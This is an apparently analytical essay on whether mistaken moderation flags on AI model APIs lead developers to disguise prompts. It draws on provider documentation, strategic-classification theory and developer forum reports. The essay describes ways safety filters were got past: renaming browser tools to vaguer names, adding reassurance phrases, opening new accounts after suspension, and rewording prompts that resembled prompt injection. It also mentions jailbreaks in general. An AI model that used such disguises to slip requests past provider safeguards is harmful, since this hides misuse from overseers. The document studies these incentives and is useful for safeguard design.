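# Do False Positive Moderation Flags Push Developers Toward Evasive Prompting?

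## Moderation flags, false positives and the ways developers respond

An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to a provider's AI model and use the answers. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models this way, as OpenAI does with its GPT models, and Microsoft sells access through its Azure cloud. The customer may be one developer with a script or a large firm that passes on text from its own users. Providers screen this traffic automatically. A moderation flag is any automated decision that a request, an output or an account may break the provider's rules, whatever the consequence. A false positive is a flag on a request that the rules allow.

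When a filter blocks a harmless request, the developer has a reason to change it and try again. The developer may give the provider more information about the work, or may use evasive prompting, which makes the request's content or purpose harder to recognise. If many honest customers did the latter, a provider could know less about how people use its models than it did before tightening the filter. Whether false positives have that effect is an open question, and the answer depends partly on how the filters work.

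### The path of one request

Suppose a small firm sells a tool that helps programmers find out why their software crashes. A user pastes in a crash log and asks for the cause. The firm's program adds standing instructions and a few source files, then sends everything to the provider.

A safety classifier, an automated system separate from the main model, checks each request when it arrives. On Azure, Microsoft runs the prompt through classifiers that grade hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content as safe, low, medium or high. If the grade reaches the level set for filtering, the call fails with an HTTP 400 error, the standard code for a bad request. According to *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for API customers, a blocked request instead returns a successful response with the stop reason "refusal", so software that checks only for errors will miss it. The response usually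 also includes a category such as "cyber" or "bio".

Text other than the user's question can set off the classifier. Anthropic explains in its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that its checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. A comment in a source file could therefore trigger a flag.

If the request gets past the classifier, the main model may still decline it. The model writes this refusal as ordinary text, as it would a helpful answer, so the firm's program cannot easily tell the two apart. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists refusals by the model separately from classifier blocks, although the company calls both "refusals". Anyone measuring false positives also has to separate them, because how often a model refuses harmless prompts is weak evidence of how often a classifier blocks them.

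A classifier also checks the answer as the model writes it. Many applications show text as it arrives, so the classifier can block an answer mid-sentence, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the fragment. Older systems checked the input and the output separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Claude's safety classifiers, compares that approach with checking the question and answer together. Context from the question may make a harmless-looking answer suspicious or an alarming one innocent.

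Some providers also assess activity across an account. Microsoft scores patterns of use over time based on how often its classifiers find harmful content, how severe it is, and whether the customer seems to intend it. Repeated jailbreak attempts, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, raise the score. A language model usually does the follow-up review, and Microsoft employees step in when the automated result is uncertain. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on account-wide thresholds. If false flags count toward such a threshold, a customer in a sensitive field can approach it without having broken a rule.

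### What follows a flag

The mildest consequence of a flag is a delay. OpenAI may hold back a streamed answer while it runs a further check, then release the answer if the check passes. The next mildest is fallback, where a less capable model answers the flagged request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that for Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026, flagged biology requests currently go to Claude Opus 5 and flagged requests about offensive hacking go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically, but API customers have to set up fallback themselves. Without fallback, the customer gets an error, a block or a refusal.

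Anthropic charges for requests that it blocks before any output in three of its five categories: biology, development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it chose the categories where it measured few false positives as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for these blocks in the other two categories, cybersecurity and general harms, which suggests that its measurements showed mistaken flags to be more of a problem there.

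More severe measures apply to the whole account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn a customer it suspects of a violation, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. OpenAI's guidance for its GPT-5.6 models described a measure close to throttling, in which a high volume of risky-looking requests could trigger extra checks for a time on every request from the account, including those unrelated to biology or security. OpenAI also sends warning emails to organisations that repeatedly cross its risk thresholds, and cuts off their access to the model if the requests continue, usually after seven days. On Azure, customers typically get a chance to explain themselves before suspension, except in severe or recurring cases.

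Anthropic and OpenAI both state that a block or an extra check does not in itself mean the customer broke the rules. But this reassurance applies only to a single event, and a developer who has read the rest of the policy still has a reason to avoid accumulating flags, even mistaken ones.

### The safety margin

Some false positives result from a deliberate choice rather than an accident, as Anthropic explained on June 30, 2026. Three weeks earlier, it had released Fable 5 alongside Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was limited to a small group of vetted partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its classifiers should have kept it from discussing. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced their return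 and described how it sets its classifiers.

The description places requests on a range from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with a classifier's boundary somewhere between. Because the classifier will misjudge some requests near the boundary, Anthropic moves the boundary some way into benign territory. The probably harmless requests blocked as a result form the safety margin, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing this would block many more benign requests.

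Anthropic gives three reasons for the wide margin. It lets fewer harmful requests through. It also makes jailbreaks less useful, since one that gets a request slightly past the boundary reaches only material in the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic says the Amazon finding was of this kind and reports that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Lastly, the margin let the company release the model's other capabilities widely. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) makes the same argument about biology: the alternative to blocking almost all biology questions at launch was to delay the model by weeks or months, and misuse in that field could be catastrophic.

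OpenAI follows a similar principle, at least in places. In *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?*, about the web page where developers try out its models, the company says it would rather catch too much than miss something unsafe.

The crash-log firm sits close to the line. In a follow-up post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four classes:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
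- High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Both defenders and criminals do this, and Fable 5's classifiers aim to block it.
- Low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. The company expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign uses, including debugging and log analysis. The classifiers should let these through, and a block here is probably a false positive.

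The classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has since narrowed its filters. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% after an August update, and the company's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding tool.

Penetration testing shows that "false positive" can have two meanings. Anthropic's policy permits security research that the system's owner has authorised, but the classifier cannot detect the authorisation, so it blocks the request as designed. That flag is a false positive under the policy but not under the classifier's specification. Anthropic uses the specification when it defines false positives in biology as flags on content outside the classifier's scope. The policy is the better standard for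 studying evasion, because a developer who believes the work is allowed will feel wrongly blocked even when the classifier works as specified.

In arguing for the margin, Anthropic names frustration as the downside. Its argument holds if people inside the margin accept the weaker model's answer or apply for looser filters, but it is weaker if they learn to disguise their requests, because the company would then lose some of the information it needs to tell them from attackers.

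### Why most flags can be false

Harmful requests are rare, so most flags can be wrong even when the classifier is good. Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests (0.1%) are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 would raise 950 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so about 91% of its flags would be false.

A harmless request in this example still has a 99% chance of getting through. The two percentages measure different things, and people arguing about filters easily mix them up. The provider can fairly say that it interferes with very little harmless traffic, even though a developer who knows nothing else about a flagged request can fairly assume that the flag is probably a mistake.

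In the same example, suppose the provider tightens the classifier until it catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. It now stops 40 more harmful requests but also blocks 19,980 more harmless ones, roughly 500 for each additional harmful request stopped. That may be worthwhile if the 40 include requests for help with a biological weapon, but it may not be if they are mostly questions that a search engine could answer.

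Real error rates can be lower than 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced Anthropic's method, tested the filters on 5,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai chats and found that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. If the invented 1% were replaced with 0.38%, false flags would still make up about 80% of all flags. The comparison is loose because some of the 19 refusals may have been correct, and chat users ask for different things than API customers do.

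Fable 5's filters are broader. At its launch, Anthropic reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, a figure that includes both correct and mistaken flags. If each harmless request had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, a session of 50 such requests would have about a 40% chance of at least one. In practice, flags cluster by subject, so a firm that writes recipes may never see one while a security firm sees them every day. An average over all traffic therefore doesn't show how often flags affect the developers with the most reason to look for a workaround.

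### What a developer can do next

When a filter flags a customer's harmless request, the customer can accept the fallback model's answer. The customer's other options differ in how much the provider learns from them.

| Response | What the provider receives | Evasive? |
|---|---|---|
| Report or appeal | A complaint that the flag was wrong | No |
| Clarifying rewrite | More true information about what the developer wants and why | No |
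| Neutral rewording | The same request in other words, with nothing added or hidden | No |
| Disguise or omission | A request that looks like something else, or lacks a telling detail | Yes |
| Splitting | Pieces, none of which shows the whole task | Yes, if the aim is to get past the filter |
| Dropping the task | Nothing further | No |
| Changing provider | Nothing further, if the whole task moves | No |

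Changing provider does not count as evasive, because the developer has not misled anyone, although the first provider can no longer see the work. Moving only the sensitive part to another provider is a form of splitting.

Legitimate rewording is hard to distinguish from evasion in practice, partly because the providers themselves tell customers to change their prompts. Microsoft advises customers to modify a filtered Azure prompt and try again. Anthropic suggests that editing the previous message often helps. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises customers whose requests are allowed to narrow the scope, focus on a defensive or protective outcome, and leave out details that this outcome does not require. OpenAI adds that new wording does not change whether a request is allowed.

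A developer who follows that advice may be clarifying the request or evading moderation. If the defensive task never needed the exploit details, leaving them out describes the task more accurately. If the developer still wants those details and plans to draw them out later, the same edit hides that intention, and the provider sees the same text in both cases. Statements of purpose have the same problem, because a developer can write "This is for an authorised test of our own servers" either to clarify a real purpose or to disguise a different one.

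Evasive splitting is no easier to identify. Programmers routinely divide large jobs into small requests to cut costs and improve reliability, which can unintentionally hide the overall task from the provider.

The rules address this by focusing on intent. Anthropic forbids customers from intentionally bypassing its guardrails without permission and from creating multiple accounts to avoid detection. OpenAI lists attempts to bypass safety filters among the reasons for an account warning. But providers have to infer intent from behaviour, and an honest developer who tries five versions of a blocked prompt leaves a record much like that of someone looking for a gap in the filter. Anthropic's biology post describes sophisticated attackers who make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and an honest customer who responds to a false positive by disguising the request starts to resemble them.

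Customers who relay other people's text have fewer options. The crash-log firm did not write the user's question and may not know its purpose, so it cannot truthfully clarify the question. It can change its standing instructions, screen messages before sending them, or show the user an error. The user may then reword the message without the firm learning why.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that suspicious traffic can cause a whole organisation to lose access temporarily, unless the organisation labels requests with a separate identifier for each end user. OpenAI explains elsewhere that these identifiers make it less likely that one person's misuse will disrupt service for everyone else. However, OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier once it has blocked it for a high-confidence violation. Anthropic also accepts user identifiers, in scrambled form, and makes them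 optional. On OpenAI's developer forum, a contributor to the thread *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information* objected that the company cuts off developers without discussion when the model should have refused the users' requests.

### The claim as four links

The idea that false positives push developers toward evasion joins four separate claims:

1. A filter flags a harmless request.
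2. The developer changes the request because of the flag.
3. The change hides something about its content or purpose.
4. The provider sees less as a result.

The company statements above establish the first link in general, since Anthropic admits to blocking harmless requests on purpose. They don't show how often this happens to any particular kind of customer.

The second link requires the developer to notice the flag. When Fable 5 launched, one safeguard restricted work on building frontier language models without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that the company later apologised and made it visible. A hidden restriction may leave a developer puzzled by poor answers, but it gives no clear sign that there is something to work around. Even after a visible block, the developer may edit the prompt for another reason,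 such as a bug or a change of plan. Comparing prompts before and after the block would wrongly count that edit as a reaction to the filter.

The argument is most often rushed at the third link. A count of reworded prompts includes clarifying and neutral rewrites, so it can't be used as a count of evasive ones. In the invented example, suppose developers change 40% of the 9,990 wrongly flagged requests and one change in ten hides something. That makes about 400 concealed requests per million. If only one change in a hundred hid something, there would be about 40, and the published flag rates give no evidence for one share over the other.

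The fourth link has to be judged against what the provider could see before. Anthropic introduced 30-day storage of all Fable 5 traffic partly to catch attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives, so splitting a task does not necessarily hide it from a later review. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their requests and outputs. For these customers, a disguise can mislead only the checks that run while the request is being processed.

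## What incentive theory predicts

When a filter flags a developer's harmless request, the developer has to decide whether rewording it is worth the trouble. Computer scientists study such decisions in strategic classification, the theory of how people respond to an automated rule that accepts or rejects them. The usual examples are loans, university admissions and hiring. The theory needs some adapting to fit API customers, but it gives fairly definite predictions about when developers should reword, appeal or give up.

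### The basic model

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a school that notices children from homes with many books do better. If the school starts selecting pupils by the number of books at home, parents can buy books that nobody reads, and the number stops predicting how well a child will do.

They turn this into a game with two players. "Jury" publishes a classifier f, which marks each input +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). "Contestant" starts with an input x and may change it to y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant chooses the y that maximises

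f(y) − c(x, y).

Going from rejection to acceptance raises the first term from −1 to +1, a gain of 2, so Contestant changes the input only if the lowest-cost acceptable version costs less than 2. If the classifier already accepts the original input, Contestant changes nothing. Jury wants its decisions on the changed inputs to match the true labels of the original inputs, h(x), so it has to anticipate the likely changes when choosing f.

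For a moderation filter, x is the request as the developer first wrote it, and acceptance means getting through without a flag. The truth h(x) is whether the provider's rules allow the request. A false positive is a request that the rules allow (h(x) = +1) but the filter flags (f(x) = −1). The developer will change the request if the gain from getting through exceeds the cost of changing it.

The difficulty of manipulation can change over time. In *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026), a firm's earlier decisions affect it. If a strict filter leads a developer to write a tool that rephrases blocked prompts, rephrasing the next one takes almost no effort.

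Providers do not publish their classifiers, but Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy solves the problem, because outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions. API customers are well placed to do this, since every request returns a decision. Anthropic made a similar point about Fable 5 in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI. The company said that visible safeguards have to be robust because users can probe them, while it can aim hidden ones more narrowly. That was partly why it had at first hidden the model's limits on frontier-model work.

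### Changing appearance and changing substance

People can get a classifier to accept them by changing how they appear to it or by changing the trait it is meant to detect. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming, which changes the prediction but not the true label, from improvement, which changes the true label for the better. In the paper's example, a software company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants who contribute more are improving if contributing makes them better engineers, but gaming if skill leads to contributions and not the other way round.

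A security firm changes the substance of its request if it asks for a patch instead of a working exploit, but only the appearance if it asks for the same exploit in milder words. This distinction fails for false positives because the rules already allow the request. Its true label cannot improve, so any change that gets it through formally counts as gaming, even a rewrite that clarifies the request.

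*Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) offers a better model of the clarifying rewrite. It considers users who want a correct decision, as search engine users do, and who know something the system does not. A classifier can then be more accurate on the inputs these users have changed than any classifier could be on the originals. The system's owner also benefits from explaining the rule, because users can then make more helpful changes.

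A harmless developer fits this description, but an attacker can state the same purpose. If the statement takes no effort to write and the provider cannot check it, the provider has little reason to give it weight, so an honest developer has little reason to include it. The aligned case then becomes the ordinary one, where everyone just wants to pass moderation.

### Who pays for a stricter filter

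A natural defence against gaming is to raise the bar for acceptance. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) works out how this affects people who already deserved acceptance. It defines a person's burden as the lowest cost at which they can gain acceptance, and the social burden as the average of this cost among deserving people.

Their main result assumes that looking more deserving takes more effort and looking less deserving takes none. Any classifier then has the same effect as a threshold on the probability that a person deserves acceptance. If nobody games, the most accurate threshold is 0.5. If people do game, accuracy peaks at a threshold of 0.5 or higher. Raising the threshold never makes acceptance easier, so the social burden never falls as the threshold rises. When people game, any threshold that is more accurate than 0.5 also imposes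 a higher burden.

Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 100 for how safe they look and passes anything that scores at least 50. Each extra point takes $2 of effort, and attackers will spend up to $40, enough to gain 20 points. To stop an attacker who starts at 49, the provider raises the passing score to 70. A harmless request that scores 55 used to pass without changes and now needs $30 of rewording. For a harmless request that scores 45, the cost of rewording rises from $10 to $50, so a developer with the same $40 limit gives up.

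The safety margin around Fable 5 resembles the move from 50 to 70, since Anthropic widened it partly to make jailbreaks less useful. The match is imperfect because Milli and colleagues count both kinds of mistake equally. A provider that fears a missed harmful request far more than a needless block would set a high bar even if nobody reworded their requests, so gaming explains only part of the burden on its honest customers.

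Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should often choose a threshold between the most lenient and the strictest. They suggest starting leniently and tightening gradually when people take time to learn how to game a rule. Anthropic did the reverse with Fable 5, so the first customers bore the heaviest burden.

The burden also falls unevenly. Milli and colleagues prove that a higher threshold widens the gap in burden between two groups if deserving members of one group tend to look less deserving, or if that group finds it harder to change. In a sample of about 300,000 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Among API customers, security firms tend to look less deserving, and firms that relay their users' text find it harder to change a request.

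*Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more favorable result for social media. In its model, users distort their posts toward a harmful trend to gain attention, and a filter reduces the total distortion because users stop at the limit of what it allows. However, the paper measures distortion only for posts whose original version the filter would have allowed, and it treats changes users make to blocked posts as beneficial. That is reasonable when the filter is right to block the original, but it would also count a developer's rewording of a wrongly flagged prompt as beneficial.

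### One developer's choice

The following numbers are invented. A filter blocks a harmless task that is worth $200 to the developer today and loses $40 of value each day. Rewording the prompt takes $10 worth of the developer's time and has a 60% chance of working. An appeal takes $20 worth of the developer's time and seven days.

Rewording is worth 0.6 × $200 − $10 = $110, and dropping the task is worth nothing. The appeal loses $20 even if it succeeds, because the task has no value after five days. A developer who cares only about money will reword. A successful appeal would be worth more than rewording if it took one day ($140), but not if it took two ($100).

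If the first rewording fails, a second is worth the same $110 as long as it is just as likely to work, so the developer keeps trying.

A fallback model reduces the incentive to reword a blocked request. Suppose a weaker model answers the request and its answer is worth $150. Rewording can then gain only the remaining $50, so its value over accepting the fallback is 0.6 × $50 − $10 = $20. In a loose parallel, *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) finds that decision-makers who can decline to decide tend to do so more often when the people they judge are strategic.

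Now suppose that rewording could lead the provider to suspend the account, which would cost the developer's business $50,000. If the probability of suspension is p, rewording without a fallback is worth $110 − $50,000p. This is negative when p is above 0.22%, so dropping the task is then better.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, derive the general form of this condition. They add audits to the standard model, so that a firm can check a claim and penalise anyone it catches faking. Faking stops when

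p × Δ ≥ D,

where p is the probability of detection, Δ is what the person loses if caught, and D is the advantage of faking over the best honest alternative. In their worked example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or inflate a report of assets at a cost of 0.2. With stakes of 2 and a 5% chance of detection, faking costs 0.3 in all and the applicant fakes. At 40% it costs 1.0, and the same applicant earns the credential.

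That applicant had a worthwhile honest option. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that without one, deterrence makes people drop out instead of making an honest effort. An appeal is worthless to the developer with the urgent task, so the threat of suspension leads them to abandon the task rather than appeal.

Audits can also wrongly accuse honest people. In a simplified version of their model, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best level of checking is the lowest one that stops gaming. Checks beyond that level only catch honest people, who eventually stop applying. They also find that a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations will prefer severe penalties with little checking, while a planner who counts that harm would check more and punish less. A provider that loses little by wrongly suspending a small customer would also prefer severe penalties with little checking.

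### When the task comes back every day

Appealing looks much better if the developer faces the same block every day for a year. Suppose each day's task is worth $200 if done that day, and a successful appeal unblocks all later tasks. Leaving suspension aside, the choices compare as follows.

| Choice | One urgent task | A task every day for a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drop it | $0 | $0 |
| Reword | $110 | $40,150 |
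| Appeal successfully | −$20 | $71,580 |
| Reword during a successful appeal | $90 | $72,350 |

The developer loses seven days of work while appealing and then gets the full $200 on each of the remaining 358 days. If the appeal might fail, appealing alone still beats rewording alone when the chance of success is above about 56%. Doing both is worthwhile at almost any odds, because $20 buys a chance of an extra $90 a day for most of a year. The odds may well be poor. Anthropic reported about 52,000 appeals against account bans and 1,700 reversals for the second half of 2025, although an account ban differs from a flag on one request.

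The comparison also assumes that the developer has to find a new wording each day. If one wording keeps working, a few attempts on the first day are worth nearly $73,000 over the year, slightly more than the appeal. The risk of suspension can make the appeal the better option again. A 0.05% chance of suspension has an expected cost of only $25 for a single task, but if the developer takes that risk every day, the chance of suspension over the year is about 17%.

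### People who respond imperfectly

Few developers will do these calculations. If people responded perfectly, they would either move exactly to the acceptance line or stay where they were, leaving a gap just below it. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, note that real data often show no such pattern. The distribution of US credit scores is smooth across a common cutoff for cheaper loans, and restaurant ratings show no significant jump where Yelp rounds them up. New York exam scores did bunch at the pass mark, but that was because teachers adjusted them during grading.

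Jagadeesan and colleagues propose that people aim at a slightly wrong boundary. The best threshold is then less strict than it would be if people responded perfectly, and the social burden is lower. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) call the corresponding mistake "over-defense", where a classifier built to resist gaming that never happens rejects people it should have accepted. They also describe the opposite error, where people change more than the designer expected and get past the classifier.

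*The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) gives an idea of how far people fall short of the best response. In its experiment, 100 participants divided ten hours of preparation among parts of a college application, such as the résumé and cover letter, after seeing exactly how much weight an AI system gave each part. When the weights were equal, 35 of 52 participants found a best answer. When they were unequal, only 6 of 48 did, and most put too little time into the part with the most weight. A developer facing a hidden filter has a harder problem and much less information than these participants had.

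Keeping the rule secret can also make the firm's own decisions less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) models people who estimate a secret classifier from examples of its decisions. Because people change only as much as they think necessary, many end up near the estimated boundary, and a small error in the estimate can leave a large group on the wrong side of the real one. Some are qualified people whom the same classifier would have accepted had they known the rule. In experiments with loan data, secrecy did more harm to people with few social connections to learn from. The equivalent among developers might be someone working alone, with no colleagues who have encountered the same filter.

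Biases about risk could push developers either way. Lv and colleagues include two familiar ones: people feel losses more than equal gains, and they give small probabilities too much weight. If the true chance of suspension is 0.1%, rewording the urgent task is still worth $60. A developer who thinks the chance is 0.5% will expect to lose $140 and drop the task, while one who has never heard of account-level penalties will expect to gain the full $110.

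### What to look for

The theory implies several patterns that researchers could look for in the behaviour of developers with harmless requests:

- Rewording should be more common where another attempt is cheap, for example where software can retry automatically.
- Slow appeals should increase rewording, especially for urgent one-off tasks. Customers who meet the same block every day should appeal more often.
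- If stating a purpose does not help a request through, developers should stop doing it and turn to other changes. They should stop sooner if the filter treats the explanation as a warning sign.
- Rewording should fall when accounts are at risk. Unless appeals or verified access work well, most of that fall should show up as abandoned tasks or customers who leave.
- A good fallback model should reduce rewording.

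A stricter filter could lead to more rewording or less. It blocks more prompts, which gives developers more occasions to reword, but it may also make each attempt less likely to work. In the urgent example, rewording stops being worthwhile when its chance of success falls below 5%. A moderately strict filter could therefore lead to more rewording than a loose or nearly impenetrable one. Researchers who count only total rewrites would confuse a rise in blocks with a change in how developers respond to each block.

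### What the models leave out

Most of these models do not account for what the provider learns from a request. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) describes a common way of counting errors, in which gaming does harm only when someone who deserved rejection is accepted. If a harmless developer disguises a request and the filter accepts it, the decision is correct and the loss is zero, so the disguise counts as correcting a false positive. This measure omits the misleading record the provider may now have of what the customer was doing.

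For the same reason, the theory is better at predicting whether developers will change a request than whether they will hide anything. If a disguise works 60% of the time and an honest explanation works 50% of the time at the same cost, the disguise is worth $20 more on the urgent task. A developer may give up that $20 because they dislike misleading people or because they think the disguise adds even a 0.04% chance of suspension. Professional norms could matter a great deal when the options are this close.

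Programmers habitually edit and rerun things that fail, and many will reword a blocked prompt before considering whether it is worthwhile. Some won't know that they can appeal to the provider, or that repeated flags can count against an account. Resentment may lead others to work around a filter they consider unfair, even when accepting the fallback would be easier.

The models also treat the customer as one person. In a company, the engineer who rewords the prompt saves an afternoon, while the employer bears the $50,000 loss if the provider suspends the account. A penalty large enough to deter the company may have little effect on the engineer.

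## What developers report on forums and issue trackers

Developers who think a filter has flagged them by mistake often complain in public, on OpenAI's forum for API customers, Microsoft's question pages for Azure users, or the GitHub issue tracker for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These complaints offer some evidence on whether developers change a request because of a flag, and whether the change hides anything.

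### Errors that rewording did not fix

From late 2024, some customers of OpenAI's o1 models, which reason in private before they answer, received an error message with a warning that their prompt might violate the usage policy. The message ended with "Please try again with a different prompt" and a link to general prompting advice. A forum thread about the error, *Your prompt was flagged as potentially violating our usage policy*, had 47 replies and nearly 18,000 views and stayed active until July 2025.

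For some of these customers, no prompt worked. One got the error from o1-mini on every input, including "hello" and an example from OpenAI's own documentation, while GPT-4o worked normally. The customer retried the request several times and added a phrase, suggested in another forum post, assuring the system that the request was fine. OpenAI then disabled the customer's API access and sent an email about policy violations. While waiting for support to reply, the customer registered a new account and found that o1-mini worked on it.

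The added phrase looks like an attempt to get past a filter, even though the customer had nothing to hide. It told OpenAI nothing about the work, and another participant suspected that it was causing the trouble. A second customer in the same thread resorted to changing accounts after OpenAI emailed to say it had solved the problem and the error continued. A new account could reduce what the provider sees more than the phrase does, because it starts without the old account's history of flags.

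One participant blamed a phrase in the documentation example that asked the model for its reasoning, which OpenAI keeps secret. The participant wrote a longer version without the phrase, and it was accepted. But the original was also accepted when the participant tried it, so this test didn't show that the new wording helped.

Shortening the prompt didn't reliably help either. In *O1 (mini & preview) API*, a customer sending ordinary code files reported errors once a prompt reached about 400 lines. After that, the same prompt almost always failed, even when cut to about two lines. Another customer couldn't shorten a long, complex prompt because they wanted o1 to check all of it for contradictions. They asked whether there was any solution besides moving to DeepSeek's R1 model. A third, in the main thread, got the error when asking for a Python program and reported that DeepSeek's model handled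 the request.

Most of the others wrote to support and waited. *O1 model error and no support from openai* reports that OpenAI's staff admitted the fault after several rounds of emails, then stopped replying. One customer in the main thread recovered a deactivated account after several weeks. Gaussian (2025) was still asking for news on March 4, 2025, in *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?* On August 21, a customer posting under the same title showed that GPT-5 had rejected the single word "Hello" with the same message.

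Some of these errors may have been malfunctions unrelated to the prompt's content. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates with the invalid_prompt error code* (2026) records an incident on July 29, 2026, in which the error code from the forum complaints became more common. Services recovered about an hour and a half after OpenAI began investigating, and the notice gives no cause.

The error could also be intermittent. Bentley (2025) reported in *Databricks AI_QUERY fails with certain OpenAI models* on March 12, 2025 that o1-mini sometimes rejected a question about the capital of the United Kingdom. Intermittent errors can make a useless workaround look effective. If an error randomly blocks half of harmless requests, about half of retries will succeed, and a developer who edits the prompt before each retry will tend to credit the edit.

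### Redacting, renaming and softening on Azure

Azure's filter errors are more specific than the o1 error and often name the category that caused the block. Customers can also adjust how severe content has to be before the filter blocks it, but their prompts can still be blocked after they have tried every available option.

Bell (2026) described such a case in *Azure OpenAI API* on April 30. Bell's startup handles sensitive material and had already set its filters to block only content graded as high risk. Two days earlier, Azure had blocked one of the startup's prompts. Bell's team read the text, found nothing that seemed to justify the grade, and redacted everything that anyone might misconstrue, including passages where the risk was "a real stretch". Azure blocked the redacted prompt as well.

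Bell asked Microsoft to run the prompt as soon as possible and to remove the moderation requirement, since the startup's normal work would keep producing such text. The team also applied to Microsoft for modified guardrails, which would loosen the filters further. On May 3, Bell reported that Microsoft had refused because the startup was not a "managed" customer, and that Microsoft was not accepting applications for that status. Bell called this a serious blocker after a year of building the product. Nobody else had answered on the page.

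The team's removal of material to get past a filter is hard to see as concealment, because neither the filter nor the model received the redacted passages. Microsoft therefore still had an accurate record of the task Azure was now performing. The startup gave up part of its task and then asked for permission to do the rest. Microsoft refused. The incentive models predict evasion or departure in this situation, but Bell reported neither.

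In an undated blog post, *Azure OpenAI's Content Filter*, JaviMaligno describes getting past the filter by renaming tools. The developer was building tools that let a model operate a web browser through function calling, in which the developer sends the model a list of named and described tools and the model chooses which to use. Azure blocked requests whose tools had the standard names for ordinary browser operations, such as clicking on part of a page. When the developer substituted vaguer names, the requests passed, although the tools worked exactly as before. Google's Gemini models accepted the original names.

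JaviMaligno denies bypassing any legitimate safety measure and argues that the filter only adds friction, because anyone with bad intentions could use the same euphemisms. The renaming is close to a neutral rewording, since the code and its purpose didn't change, but the new names are less descriptive of what the tools do. The developer recommends abstract names as a general practice and advises teams to keep a list matching each one to its real meaning. The customer's own documents would then describe the software more clearly than the requests Microsoft receives. This matters little for a tool that clicks buttons, but it would matter more for software that handles something dangerous.

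The post doesn't report how many times the developer tried each name, so chance could explain some of the results. In *Azure OpenAI Model Upgrades*, ShwetaI (2025), a Microsoft employee, described a similar fix on November 10, 2025. A prompt for turning survey answers into a document had worked for months, then failed after a switch to a newer model. ShwetaI suspected that its commands in capital letters and its unusual symbols resembled prompt injection, an attempt to slip unauthorised instructions to a model. The prompt went through after ShwetaI made its wording politer and its formatting plainer, but several changes were made together, so it isn't clear which one mattered. None of them hid the task, and the revised version of a second prompt described its purpose more clearly than the original.

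Rewording a prompt doesn't always prevent false positives. On March 1, 2025, Pierre-Yves (2025) reported in *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering* that Azure had graded a French instruction as sexual content when it told a chatbot to ask whether users preferred the formal or informal word for "you". Pierre-Yves had tried avoiding certain words, adding a clarification to the chatbot's standing instructions, testing in English and adjusting the filters. False positives were less common in English, but the chatbot still wasn't usable in ordinary conversation. A second customer, who wanted to summarise a set of publications about wartime Sri Lanka, reported on the same page that the filter flagged half of them. That customer couldn't remove the violence without changing the subject.

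Other customers asked for a change to the filter without reporting any attempt to reword their queries. dw-eastwind (2026) was building a system to quote prices for industrial safety equipment. On June 11, 2026, the developer reported in *Azure OpenAI API* that Azure had blocked a query about a gas detection tube, probably because the product's name included a chemical term. The developer asked how to adjust the filter and whether Microsoft offered a formal review, but the page has no answer.

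Customers made similar complaints about OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3, in an older forum thread, *Worried about being banned*. One got a picture of a giraffe by describing the needlework style differently, and another got a picture of a hand holding an egg by describing the grip in more detail. Both reworded prompts openly asked for much the same picture as the originals. A third customer, whose company sometimes spent $1,000 a day, kept sending requests despite repeated flags on pictures of a floating cat. The company later moved the same prompts to Azure and reported no further flags.

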